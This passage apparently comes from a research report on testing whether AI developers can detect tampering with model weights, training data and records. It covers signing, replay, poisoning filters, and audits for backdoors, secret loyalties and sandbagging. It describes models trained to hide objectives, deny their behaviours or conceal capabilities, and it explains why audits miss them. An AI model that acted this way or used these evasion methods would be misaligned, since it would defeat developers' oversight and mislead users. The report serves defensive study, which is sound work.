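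Executives are harder to deal with because they can override security controls. Banerjee and Aarne note that executives can also present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. If the developer's rules let the chief executive approve a release alone, a model with a secret loyalty to the chief executive could be authorised under those rules. The parties should therefore agree before the test that no single person, however senior, can authorise a change.

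Jamroga and colleagues describe an imaginary voting system in which a trusted official counts the paper ballots in private, compares the total with the machine's and announces the result. The system is software-independent, because the official's count would reveal any error by the machine. But the official could announce a false result and nobody would know. The definition of software independence covers bad software but assumes that people behave properly. A developer has much the same problem if its chief executive can overrule every check.

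Banerjee and Aarne recommend having several people approve each deployment and logging who approved it, what testing took place and how the approvers intend the model to behave. A hidden loyalty would then be unauthorised no matter who ordered it, because it would contradict the logged intention.

### Hard cases

A red team can test part of the executive problem. With an executive's consent, it could have that executive order an engineer to put through a change without the second approval. The developer fails if the engineer complies, the developer promotes the result, and nobody identifies the problem by the deadline. But the exercise cannot cover a case where several executives conspire and all sign a false log.

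An ordinary employee is a simpler case. The red team could act through a cooperating employee or use that employee's login. The developer would fail under the same conditions as if an outsider had broken in, even if the employee had permission to open the file.

If the team swaps a checkpoint and the developer rejects the substitute before promoting it, the developer passes. It passes even if staff rejected the substitute only because it scored badly on a routine test and never suspected tampering. In that case, the referee should report that they didn't identify the swap, since an attacker could come back with a substitute that scores better.

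The failure condition has to require an unauthorised change inside the developer's systems. Otherwise, the test could mistakenly count poisoned data from the public web as a failure, since such data can enter a promoted dataset and stay hidden until the deadline without the attacker gaining write access. That kind of poisoning belongs in a separate audit.

If the failure condition covers only the promotion of an altered checkpoint, a referee would find nothing wrong when the red team changes a failed safety evaluation to a pass. The condition should therefore also cover any promotion decision in which staff relied on an altered record. The referee then doesn't have to guess what staff would have decided if they had seen the true result.

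AI agents increasingly do the work of employees, and some can edit training code or data with their developer's permission. As with employees, this access doesn't authorise every change an agent makes. Someone with the authority to approve the particular change must have done so.

The approver should be a person. If one agent writes a change and a second agent approves it, this shouldn't count as approval by two parties when both run on the same model, because they may well share a flaw or hidden goal. Rivest and Wack rejected a pair of electronic vote records for a similar reason, even when the machines came from different companies.

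The referee doesn't have to decide whether the agent meant harm. Rivest and Wack treat malicious code and honest mistakes in voting software alike, because either can change the result of an election. If an agent damages a dataset through a misunderstanding and the developer trains on it without noticing, the checks that failed are the same ones that should catch a deliberate attack. A red team can test those checks by making a harmless change through an agent's account and seeing whether anyone asks who approved it.

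## What checks on data, files and training records can detect

Defenders pass if the developer's normal checks identify an altered item by the deadline. These checks work best on finished files, because staff can compare a file that should never change with a record of its original contents. They work much less well on a model in training, and worst on poisoned text that the developer has accepted as genuine.

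### How a hash and a signature reveal a changed checkpoint

Suppose a developer approves a checkpoint on Monday and loads it onto its release servers on Friday. On Monday, a program computes a hash of each file in the checkpoint, usually with SHA-256, a standard method that produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The program then writes a manifest, which lists every file and its hash.

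Next, the program signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should have. The signature is valid only for that manifest. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, which can't be used to make new signatures.

On Friday, the release server checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If an intruder swapped the weights on Wednesday, a hash won't match. If the intruder also rewrote the manifest to fit the new weights, the signature won't be valid. Either way, the server can refuse the file, even if staff know nothing about the backdoor inside it.

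A valid signature shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it. If an intruder alters the checkpoint before the developer signs it, the signature will cover the altered version, as happened with SolarWinds' tampered updates. An intruder who steals the private key can sign a substitute file, and one who controls the release server can make it report a match without comparing anything. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checking served models periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel so that the result doesn't depend on the server's software.

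An old checkpoint with a genuine signature would also pass, unless the server checks that it is the version staff approved. The manifest protects only the files it lists. Banerjee and Aarne mention that an attacker could swap the system prompt for one that contains a backdoor's trigger, so a developer should sign prompts and settings along with the weights.

### Who signs models, and who checks

Model signing has become practical only recently. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that can sign models of any size and format. The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore, which is a service that ties a signature to the login of a person or program. Sigstore removes the need to guard a long-lived private key, but someone who steals the login may be able to sign models as its owner.

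NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source software security, says it has also integrated the signing format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

A signature can reveal tampering only if someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on clusters of servers. In the usual setup, each server downloads the weights when it starts and doesn't check them against anything. Kliukovkin found that NVIDIA and others now sign their models, but operators still have to set up the check by hand.

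The time a hash check takes is not a good reason to skip it. In Kliukovkin's measurements, computing the hash while the model downloaded added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%. He has proposed building the check into KServe. Even with that change, the server would verify the files only once, when it starts. Another program with access to the same storage could change the files afterwards, and if only the main program restarts, it would load them again without a check.

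A signature on the original weights also doesn't cover converted copies. Many people run quantized models, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits to fit on smaller machines. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such models. None included enough detail about the conversion for an outsider to reproduce the file exactly.

The missing information was often minor. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai matched seven of eight files exactly after working out two settings the publishers had left out. They add that signing the converted copy wouldn't solve the problem, because whoever converts the model could sign a backdoored copy just as validly. A developer that compresses its own weights before serving them has the same problem but can solve it more easily by recording every setting and having a second team repeat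 the conversion.

### Why hashing fails during training

A hash check compares a file's hash with a known correct one, and a model in training doesn't have a correct hash to compare against. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small language model whose pre-training took 80,957 steps, each of which changed the weights. A developer can compute a hash after every step, but it only identifies the weights that training produced. The developer can't tell from it whether an intruder altered the training code.

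Hashes can still reveal changes to whatever should stay the same during the run, such as approved datasets, the training code and its settings. When a run resumes from a saved checkpoint, the developer can detect a swap in storage by comparing the file's current hash with the one recorded when it was saved. Hashes alone can't expose tampering inside the training process, because the software is supposed to change the weights there.

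### Keeping records of a run

A developer can instead record how each set of weights was produced. In an internet draft, Sharif proposes that every stage, from training data to the model's answers, should produce a signed record that refers to the record before it. The record for a post-trained model might give the hashes of the pre-trained checkpoint and the dataset. If staff later find a bad file, they can trace every model descended from it. The proposal is one person's draft, not an agreed standard. A signed record can also be false if an intruder controls the system that writes it.

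Such records slow training more when there is more to hash. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, trained only small LoRA add-ons and found that hashing and recording every step added less than 1% to the training time. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the whole model at every step, which cut their training speed by about 22%. They attribute the slowdown to copying the weights off the GPUs (the chips that do the training) and expect to avoid most of this in future.

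Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping datasets and logs in write-once storage, which lets people add files but not change or delete them. An intruder with an administrator's login then can't secretly alter earlier records. However, the developer also has to keep every mistake and outdated copy, along with any data that was already poisoned when it was stored.

Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve changes to datasets and filters, as with releases. This forces a malicious employee to recruit or deceive a colleague. It works best for changes that a person can read, such as a few lines of code. Nobody can judge a trillion weights by looking at them, so the person approving a checkpoint has to rely on hashes and test results. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that companies resist many of these measures because they slow people down.

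The most complete record would be a snapshot of the whole training process at every step. Banerjee and Aarne list what it might include: the weights before and after the step, the data used, the settings, the random numbers and the calculated changes. They expect this to create major storage problems. If a model takes up one terabyte and trains for 100,000 steps, storing the weights alone takes 100,000 terabytes. Donaghy and colleagues needed less storage because they saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and only a hash for the steps in between.

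Snapshots of a model's weights can show roughly when its performance suddenly changed, and they also serve as the backups that a separate list of security controls from RAND recommends. They don't show how the weights changed from one snapshot to the next, so the developer has to repeat the training between them to find out.

### Replaying part of the training

In a replay, an auditor loads an earlier checkpoint, trains on the recorded data with the recorded settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two should match unless the records are incomplete or an intruder added undeclared data, changed the code or edited the weights between the checkpoints.

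Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed using this to enforce rules on large training runs. Software built into the chips would occasionally save the weights, and the developer would keep a transcript of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors would then check that retraining from the transcript would produce the saved weights. Shavit drew on proof-of-learning, an academic method from 2021, and presented his design as a set of problems for others to solve.

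Shavit's inspectors are looking for a dishonest developer, whereas the developer in a test of weight protection is honest and wants to catch an intruder. This makes replay easier, because the developer's staff can see all the data and weights, but the records must be stored where the intruder can't reach them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and time-stamping all traffic into and out of a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. If someone other than the operator kept such a log, it might help expose data that an intruder had brought in.

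The main technical obstacle is that two honest runs can produce different weights. Computers round the result of almost every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In a common 16-bit format, adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. If the computer adds the last two numbers first, the total is 0, because the format cannot represent −65,503 and rounds it to −65,504.

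GPUs split long sums into parts, and different models of GPU combine the parts differently. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation that comes to 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Over thousands of training steps, such differences can add up to produce noticeably different weights.

An auditor can allow for small differences between honest replays of training by accepting a near match. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a method that measures how far the replay ends from the recorded weights, relative to how far the weights moved during that part of training. *OVIG* (2026) describes another method that allows for such differences. However, Xia and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to build up a harmful change from shifts small enough to pass.

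To make replays of training match exactly, Xia and colleagues used settings that force a GPU to do its sums in the same order every time. They replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched to the last bit. The settings made training a 7-billion-parameter model take 13.4% to 49.9% longer, depending on the length of the texts. The auditor also needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the original run.

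Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained the language model OPEN-1B with a library, first described in *Verde* (2025), that gives identical results on different kinds of hardware. They also fixed the order of the data and the order in which the machines combined their results. Anyone can now replay any step of the training run on an ordinary computer. Gensyn calls OPEN-1B the first fully auditable language model.

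That precision made OPEN-1B's software about five times slower than standard software on the same machines. With a hash at every step, it was nearly seven times slower by the team's own measurements. Partly for this reason, the team trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what a comparable open model had used. The model has only 1.61 billion parameters. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run is very unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown for auditing.

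Badash and colleagues may offer a less demanding way to replay training. They worked out exactly how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and order their sums, then reproduced the results on an ordinary processor without slowing down the original run. The results matched exactly for every matrix multiplication they tried. Matrix multiplication is most, but not all, of the work in training, so this is one component of a replay system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review from April 2026, still rated proof-of-training methods as "requires R&D".

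### The odds of replaying the right step

Replaying a whole run costs at least as much as the run itself, so an auditor replays a random sample. The developer must fix the records before anyone draws the sample, because an intruder who knows which steps the auditor will choose can leave those steps alone. Suppose a run has N steps, k of them are altered, and the auditor picks s steps at random. The chance of picking at least one altered step is

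1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Xia and colleagues work this out for a run of 200 steps and a sample of ten. The auditor has a 5% chance of picking the altered step if there is only one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. To have a 90% chance with five altered steps, the auditor has to pick 74 of the 200. In practice the odds are somewhat better, because the auditor must start from the last checkpoint and so also repeats the steps leading up to the one selected.

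Replaying a random sample of training steps works well when changes are spread across many steps. If an intruder slipped 250 undeclared documents into a 100,000-step run, each in a different step, an auditor who replayed a random 1% of the steps would have about a 92% chance of replaying at least one altered step. If the intruder altered only one step, the chance would be 1%.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by concentrating on steps where the recorded error or the size of the weight change looked unusual. In their 200-step runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the most suspicious 15% of steps included nine of the 15 in which they had quadrupled the learning rate (which controls how much each step changes the weights), but only one of the 15 in which they had skipped an update. In a separate comparison of audit times, this targeting cut the time by 49% and 67% for two sets of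 learning-rate changes but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. An auditor who doesn't know what an intruder did should therefore keep a large part of the sample random.

An auditor also needs more than the weights to start a replay. Xia and colleagues stress that a checkpoint must include the optimizer's state (running averages that the training software uses to adjust the weights), the position in the data and the state of the random number generator. Without these records, many mismatches might result from poor record-keeping rather than tampering.

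Even a perfect replay can't show that the data was sound. If an intruder poisons a dataset and the developer approves it, the replay uses the same poisoned data and produces the same backdoored weights. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Donaghy and colleagues say that auditing OPEN-1B doesn't remove biases from the model, though the auditor learns exactly which data to search for them.

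### What data filters let through

That search is mostly the job of data filters, which face an enormous amount of text. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate the problem with a calculation based on the 250-document experiment. The documents averaged about 1,150 tokens each, for a total of roughly 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poison, one token in a thousand gets through, so an attacker has to supply a thousand times as much:

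287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens

Their next example is a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens. The attacker's 287 million tokens would be 0.00029% of that total. If the filter caught 99%, the attacker would need only 29 million tokens.

The calculation assumes that 250 surviving documents would be enough to backdoor this model, which is almost 400 times larger than the largest one in the experiment. It also assumes that the attacker wants a backdoor as simple as the one tested, and that each document has the same independent chance of getting through. But an attacker's documents may resemble each other, and a filter might then catch nearly all of them or nearly none.

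Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never discards clean text by mistake, which they say is unrealistic. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the clean text, it would throw out a trillion tokens, or about 3,500 clean tokens for every poisoned one. No team could read all of that to find the poison. A developer that wants to keep its data will therefore tend to loosen the filter, which lets more poison through.

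The figure of 0.00029% is a rough illustration, not an estimate of what an attack needs. It comes to about 250,000 documents, which is a lot for one person to write but not for a propaganda network that has already published millions of pieces. The calculation also covers only text that goes through the filter. If a red team can write to the dataset after filtering, the 99.9% doesn't apply, and the developer's best chance of catching the change is to compare the dataset's hash with the one it recorded when filtering finished.

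Some poisoned data may get past any filter. Banerjee and Aarne report that in the Phantom Transfer experiments, a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also describe work on "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour appears in the training data and the model learns both by generalising. They knew of no method that could detect either kind of poisoning in the data, so the developer would have to look for signs of it in the finished model.

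### Planting samples that the filter should catch

An intruder might weaken the filter itself. Banerjee and Aarne suggest detecting this by planting known-bad samples in the incoming data. If the filter lets them through, somebody may have tampered with it. Staff have to keep a list of the samples so that they can remove any that got through before training starts.

Planting more samples makes a weakened filter easier to detect. Suppose an intruder lowers a filter's catch rate for a certain kind of poison from 99.9% to 99%, so that ten times as much gets through. With 100 planted samples, the weakened filter would miss one on average, and there is a 37% chance that it would miss none. With 1,000, it would miss about ten, compared with one for a healthy filter, and staff would have good reason to investigate.

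Planted samples test a filter only against the kinds of poison the developer thought to plant. An intruder who found the list of samples could also make sure the filter kept catching them, so the developer should replace the samples regularly and keep the list away from the people who maintain the filter.

| Check | Tampering it can reveal | Tampering it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Changes to a stored checkpoint, served copy, approved dataset, code or test record after signing | Changes before signing, files signed with a stolen key, and changes made by the training process itself |
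| Signed records of each stage | A missing or substituted stage, and which later models came from an altered file | False records from a compromised system |
| Write-once storage | Later attempts to replace data, logs or test results, by preserving the originals | Poison or false results that were there when the file was stored |
| Approval by several people | Suspicious changes to code, settings, filters or graders | Harmful data that looks normal, altered weights, and changes on which the approvers conspired |
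| Stored snapshots | Sudden damage to the weights, and roughly when it happened | A backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged |
| Replay | Undeclared data, altered code and edited weights in the steps replayed | Poison in the declared data, and changes in steps that nobody replays |
| Data filters | Poison of a kind the filter was built to recognise | Innocuous-looking poison, and anything added after filtering |
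| Planted known-bad samples | A filter that someone has swapped, disabled or noticeably weakened | A filter weakened only for kinds of poison that nobody planted |

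## What audits of the finished model can detect

Hashes, logs and replays depend on a trustworthy record of what a file or a training run should have contained. A company that downloads someone else's model may have no such record, and a developer can't rely on its own records if an intruder controlled the system that wrote them. Without a trustworthy record, auditors can only examine the model itself, and they have to look for a hidden behaviour without knowing what it is or whether there is one.

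### Black-box and white-box audits

In a black-box audit, the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. The auditor might question the model, hold long conversations with it, or write the first words of its answer and see how it continues. In a white-box audit, the auditor also has the weights and can record the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. Banerjee and Aarne include both kinds of audit in one of their four defences for AI integrity. The other three are secure infrastructure, checks on data, and monitoring that blocks bad behaviour once the model is in use.

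Backdoors are hard to find by prompting the model because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows 27 trillion three-word sequences, and a trigger can be longer than that. An auditor with access to the weights can search more efficiently by calculating which small changes to an input would alter the output most.

White-box auditors also use tools that interpret a model's internal activity. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to this activity to distinguish between two situations, such as honest and deceptive answers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that breaks the activity into features, many of which people can label with a subject such as government regulation.

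### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 and run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) gives its final results. Over a series of rounds, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models and put backdoors, which the programme called trojans, in about half of them. Research teams received some of the models, were told which had backdoors, and wrote software to estimate the probability that a model had one. NIST then ran the software on models the teams had never seen, so nobody could study those models by hand.

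The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis checks the weights for statistical irregularities without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the software had plenty of clean and altered examples to learn from. It did much worse on larger models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the suspected effect. For an image classifier, the software searches for a small patch that makes the model give the same wrong answer for many different pictures. Any such patch may be a trigger. This method takes far more computing but was arguably more successful.

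The programme's main measure was AUC, the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen altered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Trigger inversion worked acceptably in more than half of the rounds. The table shows its best result in each of the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list its scores. This selection probably makes the method look more effective than it is.

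| Kind of model | Rounds | Models in each hidden test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 100 to 288 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Models for a single language task, such as judging sentiment | 5 | 360 to 504 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Models that locate objects in pictures | 2 | 144 and 185 | 0.96 and 0.93 |
| Agents in a simple grid game | 2 | 238 and 296 | 1.00 in both |
| Detectors of malicious apps and network traffic | 2 | 120 and 48 | 0.99 and 0.71 |
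| Large language models | 1 | 12 | 1.00 |

An audit's detection rate and false-alarm rate both depend on the score at which the auditor calls a model suspicious, and the AUC doesn't determine that threshold. A developer therefore can't tell from an AUC of 0.92 how many clean checkpoints it would have to reject to catch, say, nine in ten altered ones.

### Why the perfect score may not carry over

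The perfect score for large language models came from a test of 12 models, which is too few to measure a false-alarm rate. If six were clean, software that wrongly flags one clean model in four would have an 18% chance of flagging none of them.

These backdoors were also unusually easy to find. The testers had trained each model to give a fixed reply to a fixed trigger, and the models had learned the phrases so well that they tended to complete them. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would supply the last two words when given the first. BAIT, a program from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, uses a similar weakness. It tries each word in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden reply and checks whether the model gives unusually high probability to the words that follow. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, most of which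 the team had altered or trained itself, compared with 0.61 for older methods. But it looks for a particular sequence of words, and a coding model that adds a different subtle flaw to each program doesn't have one.

The testers required every backdoor in the official language-model round to work more than 95% of the time. They later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. All four had scored perfectly before, but their results now varied widely, and the worst performed close to chance. Detectors for an earlier question-answering round, however, performed only slightly worse on weaker backdoors. An attacker may well be satisfied with a backdoor that works a third of the time if millions of people use the model.

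False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models often learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and these "natural trojans" can look just like planted ones. The detectors were also very sensitive to the settings used to train a model, such as the learning rate. An auditor won't know which settings an intruder used, so a detector tuned on one set of altered models may do much worse on another.

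Some white-box results were better but relied on information that an auditor would rarely have. In one experiment on language models, linear probes detected when a backdoor was active with an average AUC of 0.935, but they had been fitted using inputs that contained the trigger.

The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues list larger models, reasoning models and agents among the areas that still need work. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs to search. TrojAI therefore provides good evidence that auditors can find simple backdoors in small models, but very little evidence about the models that a leading developer would want to protect.

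If a developer has a signed record of a clean pre-trained checkpoint, its auditors can compare the post-trained model with that checkpoint. This gives them an advantage over someone who downloads the model. TrojAI's testers found backdoors much easier to detect when they had inserted them by fine-tuning a known model, because the detector could examine what had changed. The auditors lose this advantage if the attacker poisoned the pre-training data.

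### Auditing games

TrojAI's detectors had to decide whether a model contained a backdoor. In an auditing game, people or AI agents investigate a model that another group has trained to hide something, and they usually have to work out what is hidden.

Anthropic ran a game of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the programs that score answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. According to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found it. Sparse autoencoders were useful, but asking the model about its objective did not work under realistic conditions.

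The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The game is therefore encouraging about audits by a developer that still has its data, but less so when only the model is left. It also involved only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it can't show how often the same teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model without one.

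Human teams are expensive and can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used an AI agent as the auditor instead. They built 56 versions of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another was hiding messages in text, but only when the context suggested that the text would be used to train other models. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

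The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, using a black-box method in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the audited model to continue.

White-box tools gave the auditing agent limited help. They raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the type of model easiest to audit with such tools, but made it slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. The agent wasted time on these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

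The training method also made a large difference. Average success across all the tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that a capable intruder has altered. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that all their models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour developed less directly, because fine-tuning for a single behaviour tends to leave a recognisable trace.

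*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that auditors detected secret loyalties at low rates, which rose modestly when the auditors knew whom the model served.

### What happened when some of the models were innocent

All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included models that were not sandbagging. Sandbagging means that a model conceals what it can do when tested. An intruder might train a model to do this so that the developer underestimates the danger and releases it with too few safeguards.

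The red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. It gave some of them harmless oddities, such as a habit of using double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors had 160 hours of staff time to study the models' answers and internal activity. They identified one of the sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

They then had another 80 hours, during which they could also train the models. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still got only two of the five right, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

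Taylor and colleagues' most effective technique was to train a model on a single correct answer to a question from the test. This restored the full performance of both models that were sandbagging. But it sometimes improved models that weren't, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The researchers recommend this kind of training to developers to remove possible sandbagging, which turned out to be easier than detecting it. This difference matters to a referee because a developer could repair a model this way without learning that someone had tampered with it.

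Linear probes were more promising than studying the models' answers, and they correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model. But harmless oddities also triggered the probes, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

Taylor and colleagues say that their sample is too small to estimate detection rates. The red team had designed the innocent models to look suspicious, so ordinary clean models would probably raise fewer false alarms. Even so, the game's results are a reason to judge an audit method by its false alarms as well as by how many altered models it catches.

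### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better tools might improve these results, but there is a mathematical limit on what audits can achieve. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved two main results about an attacker who controls a model's training.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) if secure digital signatures exist, as nearly everyone in cryptography believes. No efficient auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. An auditor is efficient if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Roughly, the backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature,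 and an auditor can't produce one without the secret key.

The result on white-box audits is stronger but much narrower, covering networks trained with a method called random Fourier features. Such a network has one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. An attacker can choose the "random" weights so that they contain a backdoor, and no efficient auditor can tell them from weights without one, even with the complete network and all the training data. The proof assumes the hardness of continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the lattice problems that underlie some modern encryption. The paper also gives a similar result for another simple type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

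Unlike these networks, language models have many layers, and training changes the weights in all of them, so the white-box proof doesn't apply. The black-box argument extends to them more naturally, since a language model also turns inputs into outputs, but an auditor with the weights might be able to spot the part of the network that checks signatures. The theorem also shows only that an attacker can construct an undetectable backdoor, not that backdoors are usually undetectable, and TrojAI's teams detected many.

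The theorem means that no amount of black-box testing can prove that a model has no backdoor. The white-box attack depends on the attacker choosing the random numbers, so an auditor who could confirm that they came from an honest source would rule out that particular attack without having to find anything in the weights.

Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without detecting it first. According to Reese and colleagues, work by Goldwasser and others encouraged TrojAI to study this approach in its later years. The programme's methods could weaken backdoors, but they couldn't guarantee that a model was clean afterwards, and they usually reduced its performance on ordinary tasks. *Sleeper Agents* had also shown that a backdoor can survive safety training.

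### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has tampered with a model. The developer orders an audit that catches half of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and the audit finds nothing.

Of 1,000 models in this situation, about 100 would have been altered, and the audit would miss 50 of them. It would correctly pass 855 of the 900 clean models. That makes 905 models that pass, 50 of them altered, so the chance that a model was altered despite passing the audit is 50 ÷ 905, or about 5.5%.

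In general, if p is the chance of tampering before the audit, d the share of altered models that the audit catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The result depends heavily on d. The table keeps the 10% starting point and the 5% false-alarm rate.

| Share of altered models the audit catches | Chance of tampering after a clean audit | Chance of tampering after an alarm |
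|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 22.2% | 8.3% | 33.0% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 52.6% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 66.7% |

The 22.2% figure is the average success rate on the hardest models in AuditBench. It only roughly approximates a detection rate, because the agent had to name the behaviour and had ten guesses. An audit that weak would hardly change the developer's opinion about whether a model had been altered. An audit that catches only 5% of altered models is useless here, because it also flags 5% of clean models.

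In this example, clean models are so much more common than altered ones that a third of the audit's alarms are false, even when it catches 90% of altered models.

A second clean audit would lower the chance from 5.5% to about 3%, but only if it were independent of the first. Two audits that use the same method will tend to miss the same backdoors, so it makes more sense to use methods that fail in different ways. In AuditBench, an automated tool called Petri helped the agent recognise a model that agreed with users even when they were wrong. The agent succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts with Petri's results and 17 without them. For a model that withheld information to protect animals, the agent did better without Petri, succeeding 60 times without its results and 37 times with them.

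These calculations also require dependable detection and false-alarm rates, which no test described here provides for the largest models. The rates would also differ between a crude backdoor and a subtle loyalty. A developer that reports a clean audit should therefore say which kinds of tampering the auditors looked for and how often they had detected each kind in models known to contain it.

### What an audit can add to a verdict

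In a red-team exercise, the referee already knows whether the red team altered the model. If the developer promotes an altered checkpoint and its auditors find nothing, the clean audit counts as another failed check, not as a defence.

An audit that finds the alteration can help the defenders pass on the same terms as any other normal check, so they must give a reason that the referee can verify. Taylor and colleagues had a similar rule in their game. To win outright, the auditors had to exonerate the innocent models and support each accusation with evidence that the referee found sufficiently clear.

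A working trigger is the best evidence an audit can produce. The referee can enter it, watch the model misbehave and compare the result with an earlier checkpoint. But a working trigger doesn't show who put it there. It might be one of TrojAI's natural trojans, or the result of public text that nobody planted. To show that someone made an unauthorised change, investigators still need access logs, approvals or the red team's records.

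A clean audit also can't outweigh strong evidence from those records. If a served model's hash doesn't match the approved one, and investigators have ruled out innocent explanations well enough to be 99% sure of tampering, a clean audit with the 50% and 5% rates above would only lower that to 98%, so the developer should still withdraw the model. Where the records are intact and show nothing wrong, a clean audit adds modest evidence against tampering, mainly against poison that was in the data before anyone computed a hash.

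## How to run and score a test when no data leaves the site

Tampering produces no stolen file to prove that the red team succeeded, and audits of finished models miss too much tampering to serve as proof instead. Before the defenders start looking, the referee therefore needs to know what the red team changed. This is possible if the red team makes only seeded alterations, which are deliberate changes that the referee records as they are made.

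AI developers already do something like this with whole models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that Anthropic trains some models to be saboteurs or deceivers and checks whether its monitoring catches them. Anthropic knows which models are bad because it trained them to be.

Banerjee and Aarne propose detailed exercises in which testers try to alter a model, but they don't specify how a referee would establish the facts or score the result. The rules proposed below for records and scoring are meant to fill that gap. They adapt a standard method from cryptography and draw on two older cases, a state review of voting machines and an experiment on Linux programmers. No AI developer appears to have tried them.

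### A sealed description of each change

Before making a change, the red team writes a description of which file it will change, exactly what will change and how to undo it. The referee confirms that the change is harmless, adds a long random number to the description and hashes the two together. The referee publishes the hash but keeps the description secret. After the exercise, the referee releases the description and the random number so that anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published one.

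A revised description would have a different hash, so the red team can't change its account after seeing the result, for example to claim credit for an accidental fault. The random number keeps the defenders from guessing the description. If descriptions follow a standard form, there may be only a few million plausible ones, and without the number a computer could quickly hash them until one matched.

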